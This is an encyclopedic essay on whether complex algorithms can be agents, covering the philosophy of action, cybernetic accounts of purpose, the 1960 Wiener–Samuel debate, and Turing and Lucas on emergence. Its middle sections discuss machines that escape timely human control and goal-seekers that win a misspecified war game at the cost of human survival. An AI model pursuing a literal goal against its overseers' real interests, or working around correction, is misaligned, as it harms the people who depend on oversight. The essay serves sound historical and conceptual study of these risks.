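# Whether complex algorithmic systems can be genuine agents

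## What it means to ask whether an algorithm can be an agent

An agent, in the philosophy of action, is a being that can act, and agency is the exercise of that ability. Adult humans are the standard example. An algorithm is a series of exact steps that a machine can follow, and an algorithmic system is one whose behaviour comes from a computer program, whether people wrote the program line by line or a training process derived it from data. Since the 1940s philosophers and engineers have argued over whether such a system could be an agent. Sceptics treat "the computer rejected my application" as a figure of speech. Wong (2025), in *Interrogating artificial agency*, compares their view to the way everyone understands statements that scarecrows scare off birds or that detergent cleans stains, without thinking that the detergent intends anything.

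People who argue about whether an algorithm can be an agent are often asking different questions. Some ask whether a program that plainly does not act could become an agent if programmers made it complex enough or organised its parts in the right way. Others ask whether the nature of algorithms rules agency out, perhaps because a program can only carry out purposes that other people gave it, or because its symbols mean something only to the people who read them. Adding complexity would not remove a barrier of that kind. Even without such a barrier, complexity might not be enough, because an agent might also need a body, or a life it could lose.

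The third dispute is about whether the danger of automated control, where a system makes or carries out consequential decisions without a person approving each one, depends on the system being an agent. A faulty payroll program can leave ten thousand people without wages, though hardly anyone thinks it is an agent. But Chai and Railton (2025), in *Agency in Humans and AI*, trace some risks to agency itself. A passenger in a driverless taxi cannot spell out every turn, and the car has no time to consult anyone before it brakes, so people have to give up some control for the taxi to work. According to Facal (2026), in *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*, philosophers and computer scientists who met in May 2026 could not agree on whether talk of agency helps to explain the dangers of advanced AI or hides more immediate ones.

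### Behaviour and action

A fire that burns a log is active in a minimal sense, since the log only undergoes the burning. Ants that build a nest do something more. A woman who phones her bank does more still, according to a tradition that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Action* traces back to Plato and Aristotle, because her call is an exercise of reason.

The same distinction applies to the movements of a single person. Someone might raise a hand to greet a friend, or the hand might go up because of a magnetic pulse to the brain. The movements may look identical, but only the greeting is something the person did. Wong points out that there are two separate questions here, which of a system's movements are actions and whether the system can act at all. Philosophers mostly skipped the second because they were writing about healthy adults, whose ability to act nobody doubted, but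 for machines it has to be answered first.

In *Intention* (1957), the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe proposed that intentional actions are those to which the question "Why?" applies, when it is a request for a reason for acting. The question does not apply if the person answers "I did not know I was doing that", or if the movement was involuntary, like the spasm some people have as they fall asleep. It does apply if the person answers "For no particular reason", because someone who gives that answer has accepted the question.

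Anscombe also saw that one action can have many descriptions. In her example, a man working a pump handle is also filling a house's water supply and poisoning the people inside. Suppose he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job. Then he pumped intentionally, but his answer about the poisoning is not the kind that marks an action as intentional.

Six years later, the American philosopher Donald Davidson gave a causal account of acting for a reason, in an essay that now opens his *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001). On this account, someone who acts for a reason has a "pro attitude", such as a desire, towards actions of some kind, and believes that this action is of that kind. Davidson called this pair the "primary reason" for the action and held that it also causes the action, whereas Anscombe had held that motives are not causes. A case from the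 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the best argument for Davidson's view. Larry goes to the barber because he wants a haircut. He also wants a cream soda and believes that the barber sells it. Either desire would make the trip sensible, but only the desire for a haircut explains it, and it is hard to say what more this desire does than make the trip sensible unless it caused him to go.

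What philosophers now treat as the standard account joins Anscombe's link between action and reasons to Davidson's claim about causes. An event is an action if it is intentional under at least one description. Davidson's own case is a man who flips a switch to light a room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler: he did alert the prowler, because flipping the switch was intentional. A being is an agent if its beliefs, desires and intentions can bring about its movements in the right way. (Intentions are a later addition. A person can want clean teeth, and know where the dentist is, for months before intending to go.)

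Davidson himself raised a difficulty with the phrase "in the right way." A climber is holding another man on a rope. He wants to be rid of the weight, he knows that loosening his grip would do it, and the thought unnerves him so badly that his grip loosens. His desire and belief caused the movement, but it was something that happened to him, not something he did. Some philosophers reply that in a real action the desire must keep guiding the movement after starting it. Others require the movement to be sensitive to changing conditions. Davidson doubted that anyone would find a full analysis, so the test one would like to apply to machines is incomplete even for people.

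Philosophers also disagree about what it takes to have a belief. Most defenders of the standard account are realists about intentional states, which are states that are about something, such as beliefs and desires. For a realist, whether a system has these states depends on what is inside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* contrasts this with the intentional stance, on which a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as having them predicts its behaviour well. Some philosophers think the whole account is too demanding and offer a minimal definition of agency, drawn from biology, that a bacterium can meet.

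### The computer scientist's agent

Computer scientists use the word far more freely. Russell and Norvig (1995), in *Intelligent Agents*, a chapter of a widely used textbook, count as an agent anything that one can view as perceiving its environment through sensors and acting on it through effectors, such as motors or a display screen. They describe an agent's behaviour as a mapping, in principle a huge table, from each possible history of inputs to an output. This definition does not require beliefs or desires. Even a clock qualifies, as a degenerate case with no inputs. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* replaces the clock with a pocket calculator, which one could view as an agent that chooses to display "4", though this would not help anyone understand calculators. Both editions present the notion as "a tool for analyzing systems", not as a way to divide the world into agents and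 non-agents. So an engineer who calls a program an agent may not be disagreeing with Anscombe.

On this approach, the goal can be entirely external to the machine. An observer chooses a performance measure, such as the amount of dirt a cleaning robot picks up in eight hours, and the program need not represent that measure anywhere. This is an imposed purpose, one that a system has because a designer, trainer or user gave it. The textbook definition leaves open whether a machine could have its own purpose, one that arises from the system itself and matters to it regardless of what anyone else wants.

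"Autonomous" also has more than one meaning. Russell and Norvig call a system autonomous to the extent that its own experience determines its behaviour. If a manufacturer foresees that a clock's owner will fly to Australia and builds in a mechanism to shift the hands on the right day, the clock will show the right time, but the intelligence seems to be the manufacturer's. Other writers use the word to mean only that no human is currently controlling the system.

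Franklin and Graesser (1996) complained in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?* that this definition was too loose, because every program is an agent if taking input is sensing and producing output is acting. They defined an autonomous agent as a system that belongs to an environment and keeps sensing and changing it, both to further its "own agenda" and to influence what it will sense later. This excludes the payroll program, which runs once and stops, and whose output does not normally change what it reads next. It also excludes a spell checker that someone runs on a finished document, but might include one that corrects as the person types. The "own agenda" requirement is weaker than it sounds, though, because goals that a designer put there can satisfy it.

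The philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders tried in 2004 to connect the two fields. They define an artificial agent as one that is interactive, can operate without direct outside control, and adapts by learning. Figà-Talamanca, in *From AI to Octopi and Back*, objects that an octopus's arm also meets these conditions. About three fifths of the animal's nervous system is in its arms, each arm controls where it bends when fetching food, and a severed arm keeps its reflexes for up to three hours. Still, the octopus is the one fetching the food, and Figà-Talamanca thinks AI systems are in the arm's position. On this view, their behaviour makes sense as action only in relation to the people and institutions around them. How well the comparison holds probably depends on how long the system runs alone.

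Chai and Railton prefer not to draw a line between agents and non-agents. They score systems on seven capacities: representation, goal-directedness, expectation, decision-making, planning, learning and autonomy. A motion-sensitive light switch scores close to zero. A sponge larva, which swims towards light and picks a spot on the reef to settle, has a low but real score, and so does a robot vacuum cleaner that learns the layout of a room.

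### Consciousness, intelligence, responsibility

Agency is easy to confuse with consciousness, intelligence and moral responsibility, which people have and machines may lack. The philosopher Tyler Burge counts some single-celled organisms as agents because the whole organism coordinates its behaviour, yet few people suppose that these organisms are conscious. Some philosophers hold that agency requires consciousness, and they would have to reject this example. A system can also be intelligent without being an agent. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, solves problems that defeated biologists for decades, but Chai and Railton note that people do not usually call such systems agents, since they only predict and classify. Nor does agency require moral responsibility, since a cat that stalks and kills a bird has acted but is not to blame.

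### What "complex" could mean

The claim that complexity produces agency is hard to assess until someone specifies the kind of complexity. It could mean having many parts, but a sand dune has many parts and is not an agent.

Russell and Norvig have a good case against equating an algorithm's complexity with the length of its program. A chess machine could store the right move for every possible sequence of inputs and look it up, but the table would need about 35<sup>100</sup> entries, a number 155 digits long. A compact program that searches through possible moves could in principle give the same outputs. If length were what counted, the lookup machine would have the better claim to agency, even though it does nothing interesting.

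People also call a system complex when nobody can predict what it will do. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself, found moves that were new to human experts. Its unpredictability can't be what makes this impressive, because a random number generator is even less predictable.

The remaining sense is organisation, in which each part does its job only because the others do theirs. Chai and Railton mean something like this when they say that their seven capacities work together. Expecting an outcome is of little use to a system that cannot choose between outcomes, and learning needs an expectation that can turn out wrong. Biologically minded writers require a tighter dependence. Figà-Talamanca reports Jaeger's view that AI systems may be computationally very complex and still lack self-determination, because their behaviour does not serve to keep them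 in existence. Someone can therefore think that organisation brings a system closer to agency while denying that a bigger program does.

### Three examples

A thermostat senses the temperature and switches the heating on or off, which changes the temperature it senses next. For Russell and Norvig, it can be an agent, but one without autonomy because it learns nothing. Franklin and Graesser also count it as an agent, with some embarrassment ("A thermostat? Yes"). On the standard account, it also matters whether the thermostat had a reason to switch on. It switched on because the room fell below 20 degrees, but that is a cause, like the cause of a spasm in a person falling asleep, and not obviously a reason that the thermostat had. A realist would look inside for a belief that the room is cold, one that could combine with other beliefs in reasoning, and might find only a strip of metal that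 bends. Someone who attributes beliefs whenever doing so helps predict behaviour could say that the thermostat believes the room is cold.

A checkers program that learns, like the one Arthur Samuel wrote at IBM in the 1950s, is a harder case. It looks ahead through possible moves, scores the positions they lead to, and adjusts its scoring as it plays. By the computer scientists' definitions it is an agent, and in Russell and Norvig's sense a partly autonomous one. Its moves also change the board it will face next, as Franklin and Graesser require. Its purpose, winning, is imposed on it. But we can now answer "Why did it move there?" by saying that the program scores a captured piece highly and its search finds that this move leads to a capture. That answer looks like Davidson's pair of a desire and a belief. The two sides dispute whether the score really is a desire and the search result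 a belief, or whether these are just numbers that programmers find it convenient to describe that way. Wong notes that we can distinguish an output the system learned to produce from one caused by a circuit glitch. This resembles the difference between acting and having something happen to you, but it does not by itself show that the system is active in any substantial way.

The last example is a language-model agent. A language model is a program that learns from vast amounts of text to predict what comes next. Engineers turn it into an agent by running it in a loop with tools and memory, so that it can carry out a task over many steps. When asked to fix a software fault, it reads files, runs tests, looks at the results and tries again. It clearly fits the computer scientists' definition of an agent. A person usually sets the final goal, while the system forms sub-goals and plans on the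 way. Unlike the thermostat or the checkers program, it can also answer the question "Why?" in plain English.

On the standard account, a sensible explanation from a language-model agent does not settle whether it acted for a reason. Davidson insisted that someone can have a reason for an action, and perform the action, without doing it for that reason. The agent's explanation therefore leaves open whether the reason it cites helped produce the behaviour, and whether it had the belief or desire it cites. Davidson also thought that only creatures with language could have beliefs. He meant this to distinguish humans from other animals, and it is now less clear that it rules out machines.

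## Purpose and will in machines, 1943 to 1964

In the Second World War, anti-aircraft gunners had to aim at where a plane was going to be. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach the right height, and by then a fast plane would be two miles further on, according to Malapi-Nelson's *Merging the Natural with the Artificial* (2015). Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the engineer Julian Bigelow tried to build a machine that would predict a plane's position from its recent path. The project failed, but Pickering explains in *The Birth of Cybernetics* that it got Wiener thinking about systems that keep reducing the gap between how things are and how they are meant to be. He and Bigelow wrote up the idea with Arturo Rosenblueth, a Mexican physiologist. Their seven-page paper helped found cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals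 and machines.

### Purpose as negative feedback

Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943), in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, classify behaviour by looking only at what goes into an object and what comes out, ignoring what the object is made of and how its parts fit together. They define behaviour as any change in an object relative to its surroundings. Almost everything behaves in this sense, so most of the paper is about narrowing the category.

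"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) begins by defining an object's behaviour as active if the object supplies the energy for it. A thrown stone is passive, and so is a soaring bird, because it rides on air currents whose energy stays outside it.

In "Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943), Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow call active behaviour purposeful if it can be interpreted as directed to a goal, meaning a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with some other object or event. They knew that "can be interpreted" was vague, but argued that purposes are real at least in humans. Someone who decides to drink a glass of water chooses the purpose, and the movements follow without the person choosing which muscles to contract or in what order. This is a reasonable argument that people have purposes, but it doesn't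 help identify purpose in a machine.

Negative feedback controls some purposeful behaviour, which means that the object's distance from its goal at each moment determines what it does next, so as to reduce that distance. For example, a torpedo that steers by sound turns left when the ship's propellers are louder on its left, and keeps turning until the sound is equal on both sides. When the ship changes course, the sound becomes unequal and the rudder moves again. Rosenblueth and colleagues called this kind of behaviour "teleological", an old philosophical word for explanation by goals. The present error moves the rudder, and they insisted that they did not mean that the future hit causes the present turn.

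Feedback can also go wrong. Suppose a torpedo is pointing 10 degrees too far left and corrects so hard that it ends up 12 degrees too far right, then more than 14 degrees too far left. The swings keep growing, and it misses. Rosenblueth and colleagues noticed a similar pattern in patients with damage to the cerebellum, a part of the brain at the back of the skull. When these patients lift a glass of water to drink, the hand swings more and more widely as it nears the mouth, and the water spills. This resemblance between machines and animals led to a suggestion that physiologists could test, that the cerebellum's main function is to control feedback in purposeful movement.

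Some purposeful behaviour is too fast for correction. A snake that strikes at a frog gets no further information from the frog once the strike has begun. (The authors also wrote that all purposeful behaviour may need negative feedback, which seems to contradict this. Nahas (2025), in *Organisms as Agents*, suggests that they were using the word in two ways, since the snake needs a signal from the frog to start the strike but not to steer it.)

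Finally, feedback behaviour may or may not be predictive. An amoeba moves towards whatever attracts it. A cat runs to where the mouse is going to be, which takes one prediction. Throwing a stone at a moving target takes two, since the thrower must also foresee the stone's path. Rosenblueth and colleagues guessed that humans may differ from other mammals partly in how many predictions they can combine. This is the only place where their scheme gives complexity much of a role. Otherwise they said that the same analysis applies to machines and organisms however complex the behaviour is, and that no difference in kind between the two was yet known. They did note modest differences, such as that no machine could write a Sanskrit-Mandarin dictionary and no animal rolled on wheels.

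"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" (1943) does not attribute purpose to every machine. Designers deliberately make a roulette wheel purposeless. A clock has a purpose for its owner and runs in an orderly way, but it does not move towards a final condition. People use guns for definite purposes, but hitting something is not part of how a gun works, and anyone can fire one at random. If the target moves after firing, a bullet carries on to where the target was, while a target-seeking torpedo turns to follow it. Like the bullet, a clock that is ten minutes slow does not correct its error.

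Rosenblueth and colleagues called the torpedo "intrinsically purposeful", meaning that pursuing a goal is part of how it operates, not that it has a purpose of its own. Its purpose is imposed, because a navy wanted ships sunk and engineers decided what the torpedo should steer by.

### Taylor's objections

Philosophers rarely criticised the paper until Wiener's book *Cybernetics* (1948) made its ideas famous. Richard Taylor, a young philosopher at Brown University, then published a detailed critique, *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950). He observed that under the original paper's definition of behaviour, a perfectly still object "behaves" whenever the things around it move. This is true but does little to weaken the paper's account of purpose, because a still object supplies no energy and so does not qualify as purposeful.

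His counterexamples to the definition of purpose are better. A clock that happens to break down at midnight on New Year's Eve has reached a final condition that matches another event. A roulette wheel with a weight in it keeps coming to rest in the same place. Under the definition, both seem purposeful. Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same journal, and according to Nahas they accepted the weighted wheel as purposeful. They allowed for passive purposeful behaviour and put the wheel in that category with the compass needle.

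This was a bigger concession than it looks. A marble in a bowl also comes to rest in the same place, and the further up the side it is, the harder gravity pulls it back, which is at least very similar to negative feedback. In 1943 the authors could have said that the marble is not purposeful because it supplies no energy, but after 1950 they could no longer say this. The stopped clock is less of a problem, since nothing would have corrected it if it had stopped at noon instead. It shows that "reaches a final condition" is too weak a test, but it does not refute the feedback test.

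Taylor also imagined a ship towing a torpedo by a rope tied to the torpedo's nose. The torpedo follows the ship's every turn, the rope pulls it back when a wave knocks it aside, and it may well eventually hit the hull. Malapi-Nelson thinks that this trivialised Wiener's view. But the reply available in 1943 was again that the ship does the pulling, and once passive things can have purposes, the towed torpedo and the homing torpedo differ only in where their energy comes from, which seems an odd thing for purpose to depend on.

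The hardest objection to the 1943 definition is that people look for things that are not there. In 1918, the American philosopher Ralph Barton Perry had discussed the case of someone hunting for a pin, who is still hunting for one even though there may be none in the room. If a goal is a relation to an actual object, and that object has to send signals that guide the search, then the hunt has no goal when there is no pin.

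A good engineering answer is that the goal is a setting in the machine, so the thing it describes need not exist. A thermostat set to 20 degrees compares the room with that setting even if the boiler is broken and the room never reaches it, and a torpedo can circle when there is no target in the sea. But Rosenblueth and Wiener could not give this answer without dropping their method. In their reply, as quoted by Nahas, they insisted that purpose must "be recognizable from the nature of the act" and not from the structure of whatever is acting. The objection therefore succeeds against their definition, but a feedback machine may still have a goal in some other sense that requires looking inside it.

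In their reply, they had little patience with the rest. Malapi-Nelson reports that they thought Taylor was relying on an outdated Newtonian picture of causes, a "philosopher's physics", and dismissed some of his points as merely verbal. They also gave their own example, which heads the chapter *The Engineering of Purpose*. A car follows a man down a road to run him over. They asked what difference it makes to our analysis of the car's behaviour whether a person is driving or sensors and mechanical controls do the steering.

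It makes almost no difference to the man on the road whether a human driver or a steering mechanism is aiming the car at him, since he has to jump either way. But a single chase doesn't reveal every difference between them. A human driver might have mistaken the man for someone else, and would brake on seeing his face. A driver might also want him dead for an inheritance, and give up the chase on hearing that the money has gone. Someone who watched the car for long enough, in enough situations, could learn a good deal about which of these was true. So the car example supports the idea that behaviour is good evidence of purpose, but it doesn't show that a steering mechanism has everything the driver has.

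In a rejoinder, Taylor admitted that he should have said what he meant by purpose, and defined it. On his account, someone acts purposefully if they desire some future state of affairs, believe that a course of behaviour will help to bring it about, and behave in that way. The belief can be tacit: a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about it. This combination of desire and belief is close to the "primary reason" that Davidson would describe 13 years later. Taylor also pointed out that in 1917 Perry had reviewed nearly the same theory as Wiener's, including the examples of the thermostat and the steam-engine governor.

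A torpedo that reaches a ship has also burned fuel, made a noise and come to a stop. He then asked how an observer could know which of these results was the goal without implicitly relying on the purposes of the people who fired it.

In 1943 the German navy introduced a torpedo that steered by propeller noise. Allied ships began towing noisemakers, and the torpedoes went for those instead. The decoys served as an experiment, showing that the torpedo steered towards loudness rather than ships, whatever its makers intended. An observer can therefore identify a machine's goal without asking the navy, though it may be narrower than the goal the navy wanted. Identifying the goal this way does not make it the torpedo's own. The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Nahas discusses at length, complained that cyberneticians had confused serving a purpose with having one, and feedback alone does not distinguish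 the two.

### Wiener's view in the early 1950s

Dominique Dubarle, a Dominican friar, reviewed Wiener's *Cybernetics* for the French newspaper *Le Monde* and imagined a machine that would govern whole societies by predicting how people would behave. Wiener (1950) replied in *The Human Use of Human Beings* that such a machine was far too crude to seize control of anyone and had nothing like the independent purposes of a human being. He thought the real danger was that some people would use such machines to increase their power over everyone else, or that politicians would come to govern as though people were parts in a mechanism. He kept the passage when he revised the book in 1954.

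In the early 1950s Wiener attributed the danger to human failings, but another argument in the same book fits less neatly with that view. He warned that a machine that cannot learn will follow its instructions literally, and that one that can learn will not necessarily decide as we would have. Anyone who hands a decision to either kind without understanding this remains responsible for the result. He still meant this mostly as a warning to irresponsible people. Ten years later he was also making an argument about the machines themselves, in which careful people were at risk too.

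### The argument of 1960

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that machines can exceed some of their designers' limitations, "and in doing so they may be both effective and dangerous". He rejected the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that has not been put into it, which people took to mean that a machine's maker can always step in and change what it does. Ada Lovelace had said something similar to the popular belief in 1843, and Alan Turing had replied in 1950 that machines often surprised him.

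Wiener's evidence came from checkers programs. A simple program gives fixed weights to features of the board, such as the number of pieces on each side and how freely they can move, and picks the move with the highest total. Opponents soon find its play rigid. A learning program periodically stops to review its past games and calculates which weights would best have separated its wins from its losses and draws. It then plays with the new weights, so a trick that used to beat it may no longer work. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play and training, such learning programs were markedly better at checkers than the people who had programmed them. He concluded that they "most definitely escape from the completely effective control" of their makers.

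He was describing work like that of Arthur Samuel at IBM, whose 1959 report gave an even shorter time of 8 or 10 hours. The machines had limits. People had chosen the list of features, and the programs were clumsy at finishing off a beaten opponent because they used the same strategy on a nearly empty board as on a full one.

Samuel's program shows that a program can follow its instructions exactly and still make moves that its programmer neither foresaw nor could have matched. It shows little about losing control, because Samuel wanted the program to beat him and could have switched it off between any two moves. Wiener needed other premises, mainly about speed, to argue that such machines were dangerous.

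Wiener granted that people may be able to understand any machine "sooner or later", but they may understand it too late to act, just as brakes are no use to a driver who sees a wall only after hitting it. He explained this in the terms of the 1943 paper. Human control of a machine is itself feedback, since we watch what the machine does, compare that with what we want, and correct it. He compared an operator who gets no timely information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who can't stand up because he can't sense his body's position. Wiener had used feedback in 1943 to explain how a machine can have a purpose, and he now used it to explain how the person in charge of a machine can fail to achieve one.

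In his plainest example, someone programs a bottle factory for maximum productivity. The owner goes bankrupt with a huge stock of bottles that nobody will buy, before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier.

Wiener gave no figures, so these are invented. Suppose a bottle costs 10 cents to make and sells for 12, and customers buy one million bottles a month. The owner has $1 million in the bank. The new automatic factory makes three million bottles a month, at a cost of $300,000. Sales bring in $120,000, so the factory loses $180,000 a month. If the sales figures take six months to reach the owner, the factory will have lost $1.08 million by then, and the owner will be bankrupt with 12 million unsold bottles in the warehouse.

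Changing any one of these conditions would save the business. If the figures arrive after one month, the owner has lost $180,000 and can stop the machines. If the factory makes only 1.1 million bottles a month, it still earns $10,000 a month despite the surplus, and a six-month delay does no harm. If the instruction had been to make as many bottles as customers bought, the factory would have earned $20,000 a month at any speed. The cost of the unsold bottles is the monthly surplus times the cost of a bottle times the number of months before anyone notices. What the factory wants does not enter into the calculation. The factory also did exactly as it was told, and a breakdown in the second month would have reduced the loss.

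The example requires at most the thin sense of purpose from 1943. A factory that ran its machines at full speed, with no feedback from any goal, would have ruined the owner just as fast. Feedback makes things worse in a different way, because a system that corrects its errors will also correct for obstacles. If a conveyor belt jams, a factory controlling its output might reroute the bottles, and the jam would no longer protect the owner.

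Wiener's other case was nuclear war. He thought it quite likely that learning machines would one day decide when to push the button. Nobody could train them on real wars, because enough wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first, so they would have to learn from war games. If a game's rules for winning leave out something the country cares about, the machine may find a policy that wins on points "at the cost of every interest we have at heart", including survival. Learning adds to the danger here in a way it did not in the factory, because the better the machine gets at the game, the more likely it is to find strategies that raise the score but harm the country's interests.

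Wiener linked these cases to old stories about magic that grants wishes literally. In W. W. Jacobs's "The Monkey's Paw", a man wishes for £200 and gets it as compensation for his son's death in a factory. Wiener wrote that if we start a machine that we cannot interrupt in time, we need to be certain that the purpose we gave it is the one we actually want, and not just "a colorful imitation of it". Since 2008, writers on AI risk have returned to this warning and developed the problem of badly specified goals in much more detail.

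Wiener's comparison of machines to slaves is a weaker part of the article. An owner wants a slave who is both intelligent and obedient, he argued, but complete intelligence and complete obedience do not go together, and clever Greek slaves must often have managed their Roman masters. He said that as machines improve, the day when they dominate us comes nearer, as the novelist Samuel Butler had predicted in the nineteenth century. But unlike the bottle factory, a slave has wishes that compete with the master's, so the comparison suggests a conflict of wills that the rest of the article does not establish or need.

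### Samuel's refutation

Samuel replied in *Science* that September, using Wiener's title with "A Refutation" added. He was well placed to answer because the best evidence in Wiener's article came from the kind of program Samuel wrote.

He agreed that machines exceed their designers in some respects. A car goes faster than the engineer who designed it can run, and road deaths show that it is dangerous. But he wrote that a machine is not a genie and "does not possess a will". He argued that, barring the odd malfunction, nothing comes out of a machine that has not gone in, and its conclusions follow logically from the program and the data. Any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones it derives from the programmer's by rules the programmer also supplied.

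Samuel meant his argument to cover machines more complex than those of his day. He allowed that programs might rewrite their own rules, or the rules for rewriting the rules, and that one machine might design a better one. But he said the machine would still need instructions to do so, and there would always be a complete gap between carrying out a person's wishes, however elaborately, and having a will. Anyone who thought otherwise, he said, must either believe in magic or believe that human will is an illusion too. He is an early and clear example of someone who thinks that no amount of complexity turns a program into an agent.

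The last step is too quick. On Davidson's account, people's actions have causes and are still things they do, so both people and machines can be products of causes without anybody's will being an illusion. Samuel needs a further reason why an intention that came from a programmer can never become the machine's own, since people also get many of their aims from parents and teachers. He may be right that there is a difference, but he mostly asserts it.

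Samuel's argument answers Wiener's point about slaves, and it is a fair reply to anyone who reads "escape from control" as a kind of rebellion. But it does not address the bottle factory. The owner could agree with Samuel that the factory has no will, that its only intention is the one the owner gave it, and that nothing came out that had not been put in, and still go bankrupt. In fact, the loss happens because Samuel is right about the machine, since a factory with some judgement of its own might have stopped production.

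Samuel challenged one premise that Wiener needs, that programming a machine to learn takes away the designer's effective understanding of how it reaches its conclusions. He argued that the conclusions follow logically from what the programmer put in. But people often do not know what follows from things they know, and Wiener's point was about how long it takes to find out. For example, the rules of chess settle whether White can force a win, but a person can learn those rules in an afternoon and be no closer to the answer.

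Samuel had the stronger argument about the actual checkers program, though. The 1959 version scored a position using 16 features at a time, from a list of 38. He could print the weights and read them, so he could work out why the program had made a move, and taking the time to do so would cause no harm. Wiener's claim about lost understanding was a forecast, and checkers gave it little support.

Samuel allowed that the forecast might come true for "neural nets", machines built from many simple connected elements loosely modelled on nerve cells. Nobody would know the internal connections in detail, so nobody could predict exactly what such a machine would do. He was not worried yet, because the largest nets anyone could build were closer in size to a flatworm's nervous system than to a human brain. But he wrote that if neural nets became practical, people would need to look at the implications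 much more closely than he or Wiener had. Today's language models are neural networks with billions of learned weights, compared with 16 in Samuel's checkers program.

Samuel remained cautious about what his checkers program had achieved. Reporting on a much stronger version in 1967, he said that getting it to generate its own features, instead of choosing from a list he had written, seemed as far off as it had in 1959. This supports his side of the argument about originality, at least for that program, because a person had devised the features that it weighted. The limit came from the methods of the time and does not apply to all programs. AlphaZero later learned chess and Go from little more than the rules, with no human list of features.

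### *God and Golem, Inc.*

Wiener kept to his position. In the preface to the 1961 edition of *Cybernetics*, he wrote that the social dangers he had once warned about "have risen well above the horizon". His last statement on the subject was *God & Golem, Inc.*, a short book from 1964, the year he died.

Wiener was more careful there about the checkers program. It had beaten Samuel fairly consistently for a time, but Wiener mentioned that Samuel was no expert at the game and had learned to beat it again with some instruction and practice. Wiener saw no difference in principle between how the program had learned to win and how a person learns, but he did not claim that it wanted to win.

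Wiener also brought the human failings he had discussed in 1950 into this argument. He described "gadget worshippers", who admire machines for being free of human limits. He thought some of them also had a less respectable motive, which was to avoid blame for dreadful decisions by leaving them to a machine, much as a subordinate can say that he was following orders. He named Adolf Eichmann, whom Israel had recently tried and hanged for his part in the Holocaust, as someone who had used that defence. These motives help explain why anyone would put a fast and literal machine in charge of something important. The 1960 article had explained only how such a machine could do damage.

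He also returned to the war game and stated the problem more exactly. A machine that plays to win will pursue victory regardless of the consequences, even the destruction of its own side, unless its program explicitly includes survival in the definition of victory. He wrote that a goal-seeking mechanism "will not necessarily seek our goals" unless we design it to. In most of life we can look ahead a little, act, and deal with difficulties as they come up. With a machine too fast to correct, the designers would have to foresee every step, and mistakes of foresight would do far more harm than they used to.

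Wiener wanted people to correct machines' work when there was time to do so. Machine translation in 1964 was not good enough to trust with anything important, so he proposed keeping an expert human translator in the system to criticize and correct its work, and to teach it as a schoolteacher would.

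## Whether enough complexity could turn a program into a mind, 1950 to 1990

Alan Turing argued for something close to the opposite ten years before Samuel wrote that no program, however elaborate, could acquire a will. Turing (1950) proposed a test, the "imitation game", in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Much of the paper answers objections that a machine could never do well at this. One came from Ada Lovelace, who had written about the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage designed but never finished. She held that it could not originate anything and could only do "whatever we know how to order it to perform".

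Turing thought Lovelace's claim that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything was a fair summary of the evidence she had, but that it did not show what such machines could never do. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed it could have imitated any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate things, a big and fast enough Analytical Engine could too. This doesn't establish that any of them can, but it does mean that pointing to a newer kind of digital computer isn't enough to answer Lovelace.

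### A mind above critical size

Turing then compared a mind to an atomic pile, an early kind of nuclear reactor. A neutron entering a small pile splits an atom and releases more neutrons, but many of these escape and the reaction dies away. Above a critical size, each neutron leads on average to more than one other, and the reaction grows until it destroys the pile. Turing thought most human minds were below the critical size, since an idea put to them produces on average less than one idea in reply, but that a few respond with a whole theory. He asked whether a machine could be "supercritical" too.

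Some arithmetic that Turing did not give shows why the comparison appeals to people who think complexity could produce a mind. If each idea leads on average to 0.5 more, one idea from outside produces two in total, counting itself. At 0.9 the total is ten, at 0.99 it is a hundred, and at 1 it grows without limit. A small increase near 1 therefore raises the total greatly, even though nobody has added a new kind of part.

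But the comparison holds only if the things multiplying inside the machine are ideas. A program that prints a random sentence, then two more in response, then four, is supercritical in the same sense, but nobody would say it had a theory. Turing acknowledged that the passage was not an argument and described it as one of his "recitations tending to produce belief".

Turing did not think size alone would be enough. He guessed that a machine would need about a billion binary digits of storage to play the imitation game well, and calculated that 60 programmers could fill that storage in 50 years if they threw nothing away. He suggested instead writing a simple program like a child's mind and teaching it. He expected that the teacher would often know very little about what was going on inside the machine.

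Even a small program can be unpredictable. Turing had one on the Manchester computer that used only 1,000 units of storage. It took a sixteen-figure number and returned another, and he defied anyone to work out from its outputs what it would return for a new number.

### Weak and strong emergence

The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas answered Turing in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (1961), a paper that became better known for its use of mathematical logic. He accepted that complexity often makes a difference in kind, and that a complicated enough machine might start doing things on its own account. "But then it would cease to be a machine", he wrote. By a machine he meant something whose overall behaviour we can understand from the workings of its parts. If engineers built something we could not understand this way, he argued, they would have created a mind, much as parents do.

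This partly wins the argument by definition. Philosophers have since distinguished weak from strong emergence, which helps to clarify the dispute. Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, calls a large-scale phenomenon weakly emergent if it is unexpected given the principles that govern the small parts, and strongly emergent if nobody could deduce it from the facts about the parts, even in principle. Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, had defined the weak kind more strictly, as a phenomenon that we can derive from the rules for the parts and the outside conditions, but only by simulating the system step by step. Weak emergence in this sense doesn't depend on human ignorance, because even a being with unlimited powers of calculation would have to run the simulation.

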